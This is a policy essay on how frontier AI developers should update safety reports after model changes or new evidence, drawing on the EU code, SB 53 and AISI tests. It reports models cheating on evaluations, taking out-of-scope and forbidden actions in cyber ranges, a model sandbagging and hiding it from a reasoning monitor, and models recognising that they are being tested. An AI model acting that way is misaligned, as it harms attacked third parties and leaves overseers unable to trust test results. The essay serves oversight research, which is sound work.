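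A better remedy is to reverse the default and require the developer to re-evaluate the model unless its tests rule out an increase larger than a set margin. With a margin of 20 points, the Mythos results would require a re-evaluation because they are compatible with a rise of 60 points. A developer whose model had stayed at 30% would need about 65 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of showing that the increase was below the margin, using a one-sided 5% test. It could choose between running more attempts and re-evaluating the model. Some unchanged models would be re-evaluated unnecessarily, but developers would no longer benefit from testing little.

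A simpler rule would ignore statistical significance and act on any rise of at least three successes out of ten. It would have applied to Mythos immediately, but it would also produce false alarms. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance of success, the newer one would score at least three more successes than the older one about 13% of the time. That error rate seems acceptable if a false alarm leads to a one-page addendum, but less so if it leads to a month of testing.

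The change in the success rate may matter less than the older checkpoint's ability to complete the attack at all. A report that relied on the model being unable to do so would have been wrong before the newer checkpoint existed. An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts are independent, three attempts at a 30% success rate give a 66% chance of at least one success, and three at 60% give a 94% chance.

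### How small updates add up

Suppose a developer must re-evaluate a model whenever an update raises its success rate on the simulated attack by more than 5 percentage points. The developer makes ten updates that each add 3 points, raising the rate from 30% to 60%. If each version is compared only with the one before, no update passes the threshold, although the total rise is as large as the observed gap between the Mythos checkpoints. The developer also could not realistically measure the individual steps, because reliably detecting the first 3-point rise would take nearly 3,800 attempts per version, compared with about 50 for the whole change.

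The developer should therefore compare each new version with the one evaluated in the last full report. In this example, the second update would raise the rate to 36% and require a re-evaluation. As with rotating tests, this works only if the developer keeps the old snapshot, or at least enough comparable results from it.

The EU threshold already works roughly this way, because the developer has to consider whether its original justification still holds. SB 53 refers to a modified version of "an existing frontier model", which could mean the version in the last report or the one deployed immediately before the change. Abraham and Bucknall's capability trigger would also need a baseline, but they don't specify one.

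A fixed baseline still can't combine different kinds of change into one score. A developer might slightly loosen a filter, add a tool and double the inference compute, and together these changes could allow an attack that none would allow alone. A rule could require the developer to retest the whole system after every ten entries in the log of component changes, or at the next quarterly report if that came sooner. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, and the rule would need to count each edit separately because a developer could combine several in one entry.

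### What developers did in 2026

Developers now commonly publish new safety documents for point releases, which raise the version number only slightly. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, had its own system card. It was a point release, but it did markedly better at coding than earlier versions on OpenAI's own benchmarks, according to Fortune (2026). A rule that exempted point releases would have exempted this model, even though it was OpenAI's first "High" risk model in cybersecurity. A watchdog claimed that the release violated SB 53, while OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident in its compliance.

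Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro is closer to an update. According to Abraham and Bucknall, it reports how the model's refusal rate and other safety results changed from Gemini 3 Pro. Customers can see where the new version is better and where it is worse without comparing two long documents. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is longer, at more than 200 pages, and includes comparisons with earlier Opus models.

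California's wording might not have required OpenAI's appendix on dots, since these agents could run on unmodified GPT-6 Astra weights. The EU code fits the case much better because it includes new uses and integrations as a ground for updating a report.

All three companies wrote these documents when they had something new to announce. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied document substantial safety re-evaluations for major releases, but few developers flag smaller safety-relevant changes in their changelogs.

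## Updates when new evidence changes the risk estimate

A safety report can become wrong even if the developer doesn't change the model. Testers may find a better way to bring out its abilities or design a harder test. The model may cause an incident, or an outsider may notice something the developer missed. Developers know when they have loosened a classifier, but they can't predict when this kind of evidence will appear. A rule for these updates therefore has to specify what evidence requires one and how quickly the developer must respond.

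### What a test result measures

A test result shows what a model did in one setup. The testers choose the prompt, the tools, the time limit, the number of attempts and the harness, which is the software that passes each task to the model and carries out its actions. If they choose badly, the model may fail at something it could do for a more skilful user. Tests can therefore show that a model can do a task, but not that it can't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

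The time limit on a test can greatly change the measured success rate. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time as 42.6 hours, so at least six of the 11 runs took at least that long. If AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, it would have recorded at most five successes in those 11 runs, and the model would have appeared to fail more often than it succeeded.

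The way a test is scored can also change the risk estimate. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats. Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as a warning level. But the model had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI published both figures. A reader who saw only the lower one might have concluded that the model knew less than the experts.

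The ARC Prize Foundation reported an even larger effect in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the higher score is a better guide to what a determined user could get Astra to do.

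METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, depends on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures and higher if they count as successes. In its June 2026 post, METR gives figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and does not consider any of them robust. Cheating is common enough to affect other tests too. AISI found that every model it tested sometimes took out-of-scope or forbidden actions to complete its cybersecurity tasks, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the rate of attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%.

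| Model and test | What varied | Results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 puzzles | The harness | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's time horizon | How METR counted cheating | 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, laboratory questions | How OpenAI counted refusals | 63.3% or 90% |

The puzzle scores and time horizons show how much a result can change without any change to the model. They do not measure danger directly, because solving puzzles is harmless and a model that can work for 71 hours may do harmless work. Still, a company that used a basic harness to conclude that its model couldn't carry out a cyberattack should be less confident in that conclusion after seeing the ARC scores.

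A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this unprompted. The result doesn't show that Astra has ever done so, but it is a reason to treat low scores from very capable models as provisional.

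### Evidence that counts under the EU code

Besides changes to a model and its uses, Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives these examples of grounds for updating a Model Report:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed in advance has occurred.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model "or a similar model".
- New developments have materially weakened the link between the tests and real-world behaviour, materially improved the best available testing methods, or otherwise suggested that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

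Because of the words "or a similar model", a company may have to update its report after another company's accident. For example, AISI found that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack. Other developers of similarly capable models would have reason to check whether their reports had ruled out this behaviour. They can do this properly only if the tester or the affected company publishes enough detail, as AISI did.

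A new testing method is an unusual reason to update a report because it can apply before anyone has tried the method on the model in question. In the summer of 2026, AISI showed that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability. Any company whose safety argument depended on a test with a tight limit then had some reason to doubt the result. When a better method appears, it is sensible to repeat the few tests on which the safety argument depends and to update the report only if the results differ enough to matter.

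California has no equivalent, because SB 53 doesn't require a new report when evidence emerges that an unmodified model is riskier than previously estimated. Anthropic's 2025 proposal has the same gap.

### Conditions stated in advance

Under Measure 7.2, the developer must list what would invalidate its justification before it knows the results of later tests. This makes a bad result harder to dismiss, just as registering hypotheses before an experiment keeps scientists from adjusting them to fit the data.

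The list is useful only if the conditions are specific. A condition such as "significant new evidence of misalignment" would leave the company to decide what is significant, whereas an outsider could check whether "an independent test finds that the model attacks forbidden targets more often than its predecessor." A specific condition can also include the test and the margin, which prevents an argument over whether a difference of one percentage point is enough.

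A company can't list every way its risk estimate could be wrong, and it might dismiss a surprise because it isn't on the list. The code guards against this by making the list only one of several grounds for an update. A more practical weakness is that the list goes to the AI Office and the public may never see it, so a university team that finds a problem can't tell whether the problem meets one of the developer's conditions. Publishing the conditions would usually carry little risk, except for any that would show attackers which safeguard the whole safety argument depends on.

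### When the clock starts

When new evidence calls for an update, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to make it, counted from when it becomes aware of the grounds for updating. The developer must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally, so the only fixed deadline doesn't start until the developer decides the update is finished.

The code is much stricter about incidents. A developer must send a first incident report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These deadlines apply only to incident reports, so the AI Office could learn of a breach within a week but wait months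 for a revised argument that the model is still safe to sell.

Suppose a developer learns of an outside finding on Monday 28 September 2026. If it spends the code's suggested 20 business days on new tests and approves the update on the last of them, 26 October, it must give the AI Office the update by 2 November. The code's further allowance of 15 business days is hard to apply here because its stated purpose is "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", and this model is already on the market.

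Five weeks seems a reasonable time for a careful reassessment but a long time to publish nothing. A better rule would have two stages. The developer would first publish a short notice describing the evidence, the claim it affects and any temporary precautions, within about 14 days, the limit that Delaney and colleagues proposed for internal models. The full update could follow when the tests were done.

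### Keeping a safety case current

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that AI developers could borrow the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It was then still an open question how to keep such an argument current after deployment, because a frontier model's users, tools and known weaknesses can all change within weeks.

One option is a dynamic safety case, in which the developer revises the safety argument as new evidence arrives. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains why this is difficult on a large scale. Someone has to collect, verify and track versions of the evidence continuously. Data from a system in use can overwhelm the people reading it. Software that revised the argument automatically would need a lot of computing power, and the field has no common standards for managing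 the evidence or the revisions.

These problems affect a service that handles millions of requests a day, but they matter less for outside findings, which arrive slowly enough for people to read. Most of the benefit comes from linking each claim in the report to its evidence, which a company could do with a spreadsheet. If the company writes that its model rarely exceeds its instructions and lists the two tests that support this, its staff can see which sentence to reconsider when a third test gives a conflicting result.

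Automation would help more with monitoring data. OpenAI states that it monitors all of Astra's external work with tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. It could require staff to review the safety argument whenever confirmed violations exceed a set number per million tasks. The number would be partly arbitrary, and a fall in violations might only mean that the model had become better at avoiding the monitor. But a fixed threshold would start a review without waiting for a manager to become worried.

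### AISI's second report on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Twenty-five days later, AISI reported that a pre-release version had completed unrequested attacks on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the simulation involved no live systems.

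Part of this had already been published. On launch day, OpenAI's card included AISI's first results, in which Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500. OpenAI added that AISI was running follow-up experiments. The rise from 12% to 29.2% presumably reflects changes in the test, since both rounds used the pre-release model.

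The important new information was the comparison with earlier models. OpenAI presented Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. AISI ranked Sol above Astra. Both findings can be right, because the tests used different scenarios. A developer may also be best at fixing the kind of failure it has already seen.

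This comparison supports a central part of OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but said it was "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public" because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. It also described the model's own alignment as the main way to avoid harm from misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer.

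AISI's test is relevant to OpenAI's case for release because it examined the model's own behaviour, which OpenAI relied on first. OpenAI could reasonably reply that AISI had switched off the classifiers that customers' requests pass through. That would have made the test weak evidence if the case had depended mainly on those classifiers.

A better reason for doubt is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it might have attacked only because it had correctly worked out that nobody would be hurt. AISI named this as the main limitation of its results. However, OpenAI noted in the card that other companies' models had attacked real surroundings after wrongly describing them as simulated, so a model that attacks only what it believes to be fake could still do harm.

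The result probably doesn't prove that releasing Astra was a mistake, because it covers only one kind of difficult task and clearer instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour in the first round. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks and found about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. But under the EU code, a developer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. An independent test that reverses a comparison the company relied on seems to meet that standard, at least if the confidential Model Report makes the same argument as the public card. For the public, a one-page addendum with AISI's new figures and OpenAI's reasons for still accepting the risk would have been enough.

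OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one. The card's changelog has entries for 9, 22 and 29 September, and as of 20 October none mentioned AISI's later report. The last entry, made the day after the report came out, adds the appendix on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. Evidence that Astra sometimes exceeds its scope is especially relevant to agents that work for long periods with little supervision. OpenAI may have updated its confidential report for the AI Office, but customers would have no way of knowing.

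The company had already moved partway towards AISI's view on 9 September, when it added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning was fair but general, and readers still had to go to AISI's website to learn that Astra had since done worse than Sol in one setting.

### A more alarming result that needed less

AISI's December results attracted more attention. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

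For GPT-6 Astra, though, this result mostly confirmed the existing report. OpenAI had already placed the model at its Critical level in cybersecurity and written that it could attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A short addendum recording the new evidence would help, but the result does not seem to undermine any part of OpenAI's argument. If OpenAI had rated Astra one level lower because it expected well-protected networks to withstand the model's attacks, the same result would have required a full reassessment.

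The lack of human defenders on the network also made the task easier, as did a setup error that gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. These flaws matter when estimating the danger to a real company, but less when deciding whether to reassess the risk, because AISI also thought that bigger budgets or better software around the model could improve the results.

### Who decides

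Under the EU code, the developer decides whether new evidence undermines its own justification for accepting a model's risks. The developer knows the model best, but it also has the most to lose from finding that the justification no longer holds. AISI can publish a finding about an OpenAI model, but it can't require OpenAI to add that finding to the model's system card.

Outsiders are in a weak position partly because they often test something other than the released product. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that when AISI published its December results, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. The reply is relevant, but AISI can't always check such claims. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's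 experts found a general way around GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration.

If outside testers find a weakness and the developer responds that it has since been fixed, the developer should give those testers access to test the fix. Otherwise, a report might replace a measured weakness with an unverified claim that it was fixed. The access could be confidential and brief, since the testers would already know what to try.

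Regulators could also require a developer to respond when a recognised testing body publishes a result that contradicts a specific claim in its report. The developer would have to update the report or explain publicly why the claim still held. Under this rule, OpenAI could have argued that AISI's simulation was unrealistic, and readers could have judged the argument. Limiting the duty to recognised bodies would stop companies from having to answer every criticism on social media, although somebody would have to choose those bodies fairly.

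### Whether the duty punishes testing

One objection to a duty to update is that it gives companies a reason to stop testing their models after release, since further testing will sometimes find problems that they then have to report. The EU code's wording adds to this because the time limit for updating starts only when the developer "becomes aware" of the grounds for an update.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Suppose a company repeats 20 independent tests on an unchanged model, and each has a 5% chance of showing a worrying increase by luck. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. If the company has to act only when a second run of the same test confirms the increase, the chance falls to about 5%. A rule should allow this second run but set a time limit, so that a company can't keep repeating a test until it gets a reassuring result.

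The code partly addresses the objection by making some testing compulsory. Signatories must monitor a model and keep running light evaluations until they withdraw it from the market. But they choose the dates, and the evaluations can be crude. Re-tests on fixed dates, with at least as much time and computing power as the last report used, would make it harder for developers to avoid inconvenient evidence. The cost of running the model need not be an obstacle. Help Net Security gives a median cost of $429 per successful run, which puts the cost to AISI of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes at roughly $5,000. Building the network took five months, but a developer could reuse a test like this until it became too easy for new models.

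When outsiders' findings trigger the duty to update a report, developers no longer benefit from not looking for evidence themselves, because it arrives anyway. But they do have a reason to give outsiders less access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It warned that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence because the testing period was short and the model was often aware of being tested. A rule that relied on outside findings would therefore need to set a minimum period of access, preferably continuing after release.

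Lawmakers could also protect companies that disclose problems promptly. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the same sentence could cover updates to a Model Report. The protection should apply only to the disclosure, not to the company's earlier conduct. Otherwise a developer could hide a bad result for six months and then publish it to gain immunity. The disclosure deadline should also run from when testing staff learn of a result, so that managers have no reason to avoid asking about it.

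No statute can protect a company from bad publicity. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* could criticise OpenAI for leaving AISI's first findings out of its launch announcement because OpenAI had published them in the card. If a company had never let AISI test its model, there would have been no AISI findings for Socket to quote.

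## Addenda, living documents and frozen reports

When a safety report goes out of date, the developer can rewrite the published text or leave it unchanged. Rewriting it gives customers the developer's current view, but investigators may lose the record of what the developer claimed at launch. Leaving it unchanged preserves that record, but also keeps a claim in the report that the developer may no longer believe.

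### Four designs

A developer can publish and maintain a report in four main ways:

1. A frozen report is a single text that the developer never alters.
2. A frozen report with addenda keeps the original text too, but the developer publishes later news about the model in separate dated documents.
3. With numbered editions, the developer publishes a complete revised report each time, under a new number and date, and keeps the earlier editions in a public archive.
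4. A page edited in place has one web address, and each revision overwrites the last.

Readers need to be able to find what the developer claimed at release, what it believes now, and what changed in between and why. Maintaining the report also has to be manageable for the developer.

| Design | Claims at release | Current view | What changed and why | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen report | Yes | No | No | Almost none |
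| Frozen report with addenda | Yes | Only by reading every addendum | Yes, if each addendum names the claim it affects | Low |
| Numbered editions with an archive | Yes | Yes, in the latest edition | Only by comparing editions, unless there is a changelog | Highest |
| Page edited in place | Only if someone saved a copy | Yes, if the developer keeps it current | Only if there is a changelog | Moderate |

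Addenda work well when there are few of them, but after ten, a customer who wants to know whether a model is safe to connect to the web has to read eleven documents and work out which statements override which. With numbered editions, the developer does that work. It has to check that a new result in one chapter doesn't contradict another chapter, which takes time in a document as long as Anthropic's 200-page card for Claude Opus 4.7.

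Editing a page in place takes much the same checking. It is cheaper mainly because the developer keeps no archive, but storing an old file costs practically nothing. Cost is therefore a poor reason to overwrite a report without keeping the old text.

### The case for living documents

An early argument for living documents came from research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a report that designers would keep revising for as long as people used the system. They considered the obvious alternative, which is to publish a new model card after every change, and rejected it for three reasons:

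- A system's effects build up over successive updates, and separate cards don't require anyone to reflect on the changes between them.
- Model cards don't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it, or what evidence would prove them wrong.
- Users often reach a model through an interface that stays the same while the model behind it changes.

Designers use the last of a Reward Report's six sections to state how often they will revisit the report and which events would make them revisit it sooner, and to keep a changelog of what they have changed and learned so far. Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the "key difference" from other kinds of documentation, because in each entry the designers reinterpret the earlier reports in light of what happened.

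They tried the format on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta launched in August 2022 and designed to improve through user feedback. With help from Meta's designers, they wrote a report that raised questions the existing model cards had left open, such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would lead the company to take the chatbot offline.

In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) argued that the format still fell short because it didn't track a system's performance on key measures over time. They suggested repeating standard tests and sorting users' complaints under the same headings. They also described how such a scheme can grow, using the example of the environmental impact statements that American agencies have had to write since 1970. Agencies had to answer every public comment. The comments and replies filled fifteen pages in one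 1977 statement, but a project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments. A living report that had to respond to every complaint about ChatGPT would be impossible to maintain.

The practical argument for living documents is that reports fall behind the models they describe. *AI Transparency Atlas* states that major capability updates and safety interventions "rarely trigger corresponding updates" to documentation, and that developers number their versions haphazardly or not at all. These claims come from the paper's introduction. The study scored how complete documents were and didn't measure how far they lagged, so the claims are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

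Publishing a report as a living document also doesn't guarantee that the developer will update it. OpenAI revises its GPT-6 Astra card in place but left out AISI's later finding about the model.

### The case for a frozen text

Anyone trying to hold a developer to account needs the report's original wording. For example, a court can't apply SB 53's good-faith defence to a statement if it has only the company's revised version.

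Researchers also need a fixed text. If a paper cites a score from a system card and the developer then replaces the score, a reader who checks the citation will think the researcher made a mistake. An auditor who has only the latest text may mistake unannounced changes for the company's original position.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise their safety frameworks, found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without changing its version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as the corrected spelling of a contributor's surname. But in early 2025 Meta removed the words "match or" from the scope of its framework, so the framework apparently no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones. Both files were labelled 1.1, so two people with genuine copies could have disagreed about what that version required.

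People can still find a frozen report after the developer has changed its conclusions, and someone who downloads the launch-day PDF through a search engine may never learn of the change. The developer can reduce this problem by putting a notice on the web page that hosts the file and printing the address where readers can check for a newer edition in every copy.

A publisher can revise a report and still preserve each earlier version. Gilbert and colleagues maintain their living documents on GitHub, a website for software projects that stores the earlier versions of each file, so their reports resemble numbered editions with an archive.

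### What goes into a report changelog

A report changelog is a dated list of changes to a report's text, with the reason for each. Unlike a model changelog, it may need a new entry when the model hasn't changed, for example after a new test result.

Under Measure 7.6 of the EU code, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, an updated Model Report must carry a version number and a dated changelog that explains how and why the developer revised it. The report must also contain the updated information, so the code effectively requires numbered editions. The AI Office receives each edition and can build its own archive.

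The public gets less information, because the code doesn't require a changelog for the published summary. Its ten-year retention rule covers records of tests and safeguards but doesn't mention old editions of the report. The word "how" is also vague. A changelog entry like "We revised the cybersecurity chapter" describes how a report changed, but a reader would still have to search the chapter for the difference.

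Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, give a more detailed model. The authors work at the software company Red Hat, and they propose a Hazard-Aware System Card, a living document that software can read. They illustrate it with an invented medical chatbot. A spike in complaints leads staff to discover that users can get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team gives the hazard an identifier, ASH-2025-0142, much as security researchers number software flaws. Engineers then make a safety filter more sensitive, add an instruction to the system prompt and publish a new version of the card with this history:

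| Version | Date | Type of change | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23 July 2025 | Minor, safety enhancement | Stronger filters against medical disinformation disguised as pop-culture questions |
| 1.2 | 15 June 2025 | Minor, performance tuning | Adjusted model parameters to reduce delay, with no effect on safety components |
| 1.0 | 1 February 2025 | Major, initial release | First public release |

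The entry for version 1.3 also lists the hazard, an incident report and the three parts of the card that changed: the hazard log, the filter description and the system prompt record. Readers can therefore go straight to the affected passages, which the EU code does not guarantee.

The example also shows that a tidy changelog can have gaps. It has no version 1.1, and a reader can't tell whether that version never existed or someone deleted the entry. No test result supports the claim that version 1.2 didn't affect safety, although adjusting a model's parameters could change which requests it refuses. The link to the incident report is internal, so outsiders couldn't verify the fix. Adding one line to each entry with the relevant test scores before and after the change would fix the most important of these problems.

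Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect engineers to object that maintaining such a card takes too much work, so they propose generating it automatically. Each time engineers build a new version of the system, software would fill in the model version, test results and filter settings, then sign the file so that readers could detect tampering. It could also block a release if the card listed a hazard without a mitigation status. Automation would work well for facts that a computer already stores, but it wouldn't help much with the argument for why the remaining risk is acceptable, which somebody still has to write and defend.

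### How much developers leave out

Zhu's study is the best available evidence on whether companies' own accounts of their revisions are complete. It covers safety frameworks and excludes system cards, so it applies to safety reports only by analogy.

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with every changelog, announcement or marked-up copy in which the developers explained a revision. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement that binds a company to a practice, however weakly. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequences, who is involved, or what the company will disclose.

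For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The changes fell into three groups, which these examples illustrate:

- Announced: Meta's changelog stated that its rule for "High" risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- Partly announced: Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions could be half as frequent.
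- Silent: OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling external research and government access to its models, leaving only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

Four of the twelve pairs came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so the rates cover only the other eight. Those eight contained 392 material changes. The companies' accounts didn't fully identify 252 of them (64%), including 118 (30%) that they didn't point to at all.

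Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict measure, companies failed to announce 70% of these weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but to be vaguer about the weakenings, as Microsoft was.

This difference is suggestive but not certain. Zhu's test gives a p-value of 0.022, but it treats every change as independent, although the same people presumably wrote about all the changes in one revision. The difference runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, and a two-sided sign test on all eight gives a p-value of about 0.07. The study also can't show that anyone was hiding bad news, because staff may just write more enthusiastically about what they have added.

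The coding is the study's main weakness. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Claude models did all the later independent checks, so no human other than Zhu coded the changes. When two further Claude models coded a sample, their agreement with Zhu on the announcement categories fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined 249 disputed codes, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Because Anthropic makes Claude and wrote some of the frameworks, a check by another company's model would be useful, and a check by human coders would be more useful.

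The rates also depend on what counts as one change. If Zhu groups the changes by framework section, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Safety reports may follow a similar pattern, since the same companies write them and have the same incentive to be vague about bad news. But a framework consists mostly of promises, which a company can loosen whenever it likes, while a report contains test results that outsiders can sometimes check. Developers also tend to write a new system card for a new model instead of revising the old one, so the 64% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for reports. Someone could repeat the study on revised system cards if the earlier texts still exist.

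### Reasons and lists

SB 53 has a rule for revising frameworks but none for revising reports. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must "clearly and conspicuously publish the modified frontier AI framework and a justification" within 30 days. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a developer is large.

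Zhu argues that this rule requires the wrong document, a justification of why a framework changed rather than a list of what changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy used more than 14,000 words to explain why the company had loosened its commitments, but fully identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. It never mentioned, for example, that Anthropic had removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's account of a smaller revision used 358 words in six items and fully identified 14 of 27 changes.

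Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Developers could do this by publishing a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, but its written summaries did not fully identify two of them.

In a safety report, a redline alone would be a poor substitute for a list of changes. Even that small revision had 15 marked edits, six of them editorial, and the redline didn't indicate whether two of the material changes made the policy stricter or looser. A redline of a 200-page system card could contain hundreds of edits. The developer should publish a short list of changes for people to read and a redline for checking it.

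The reasons for changes still matter. A list of changes might show that a company had raised a danger threshold, but not whether it did so because of better evidence or because a competitor had released a riskier model. SB 53's requirement to give reasons is useful but incomplete without such a list, which would take little work to add because the staff who edited the document should know what they changed.

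The 30 days also allow a developer to adopt a looser framework on 1 October, release a model under it on 10 October and publish the framework on 31 October. For three weeks, readers would compare the model's report with rules the developer had already replaced. Each report should therefore name the version of the framework that the developer applied, and the developer should publish that version no later than the report.

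### A changelog without the earlier texts

Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The document promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, which goes slightly further than SB 53. Its changelog lists four versions:

| Version | Date | Changes to risk thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | Initial version |
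| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised the risk tiers in all four categories and added early tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research again |

By the time Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had removed the first three texts from the portal that hosts the framework. Zhu recovered fourteen other files from the Internet Archive but couldn't find these three.

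Anthropic's changelog is better than most. It has dates and version numbers, and it names the section that changed. In the June entry, Anthropic even explains that it revised the threshold for automated research to "better reflect the underlying threat model". But it doesn't say whether it raised or lowered the threshold, and outsiders can't find out without the old wording. They also can't check whether the changelog omits anything.

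A "superseded" label on each old file would have kept readers from mistaking it for the current version, a reasonable concern that may be why Anthropic removed the old files. The company has published redlines for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it evidently knows how to distinguish versions. Regulators may also have copies of the old files, but that wouldn't help customers or researchers.

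The case suggests that a developer that will keep either an archive of every edition or a changelog, but not both, should keep the archive. An outsider can compare the archived editions and write a changelog, as Zhu did for xAI, but nobody can reconstruct the editions from a changelog alone.

### One update through a combined design

A developer could combine frozen editions, a changelog and a short summary of its current view. It would keep the editions and the changelog permanently and overwrite only the summary.

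AISI's report of 28 September 2026 shows how this could work. It contradicted OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra respected restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had revised the card three times by the end of that month, so under this design it would have reached its fourth edition.

By 12 October, 14 days after AISI's report, OpenAI would add a dated notice to the summary page. The notice would describe the result, name the claim it affected and state that OpenAI was reassessing the risk. OpenAI would leave the four existing editions unchanged.

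If the reassessment took 20 business days, OpenAI would publish the fifth edition on 26 October. It would contain AISI's figures, a revised comparison with Sol and OpenAI's argument for keeping the model on sale, or its decision to restrict it. OpenAI would put a notice on the web pages that host the older editions, pointing to the new one, and publish a redline. The changelog entry might look like this:

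| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Edition | 5, 26 October 2026 |
| Model | No change |
| Claim affected | Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions |
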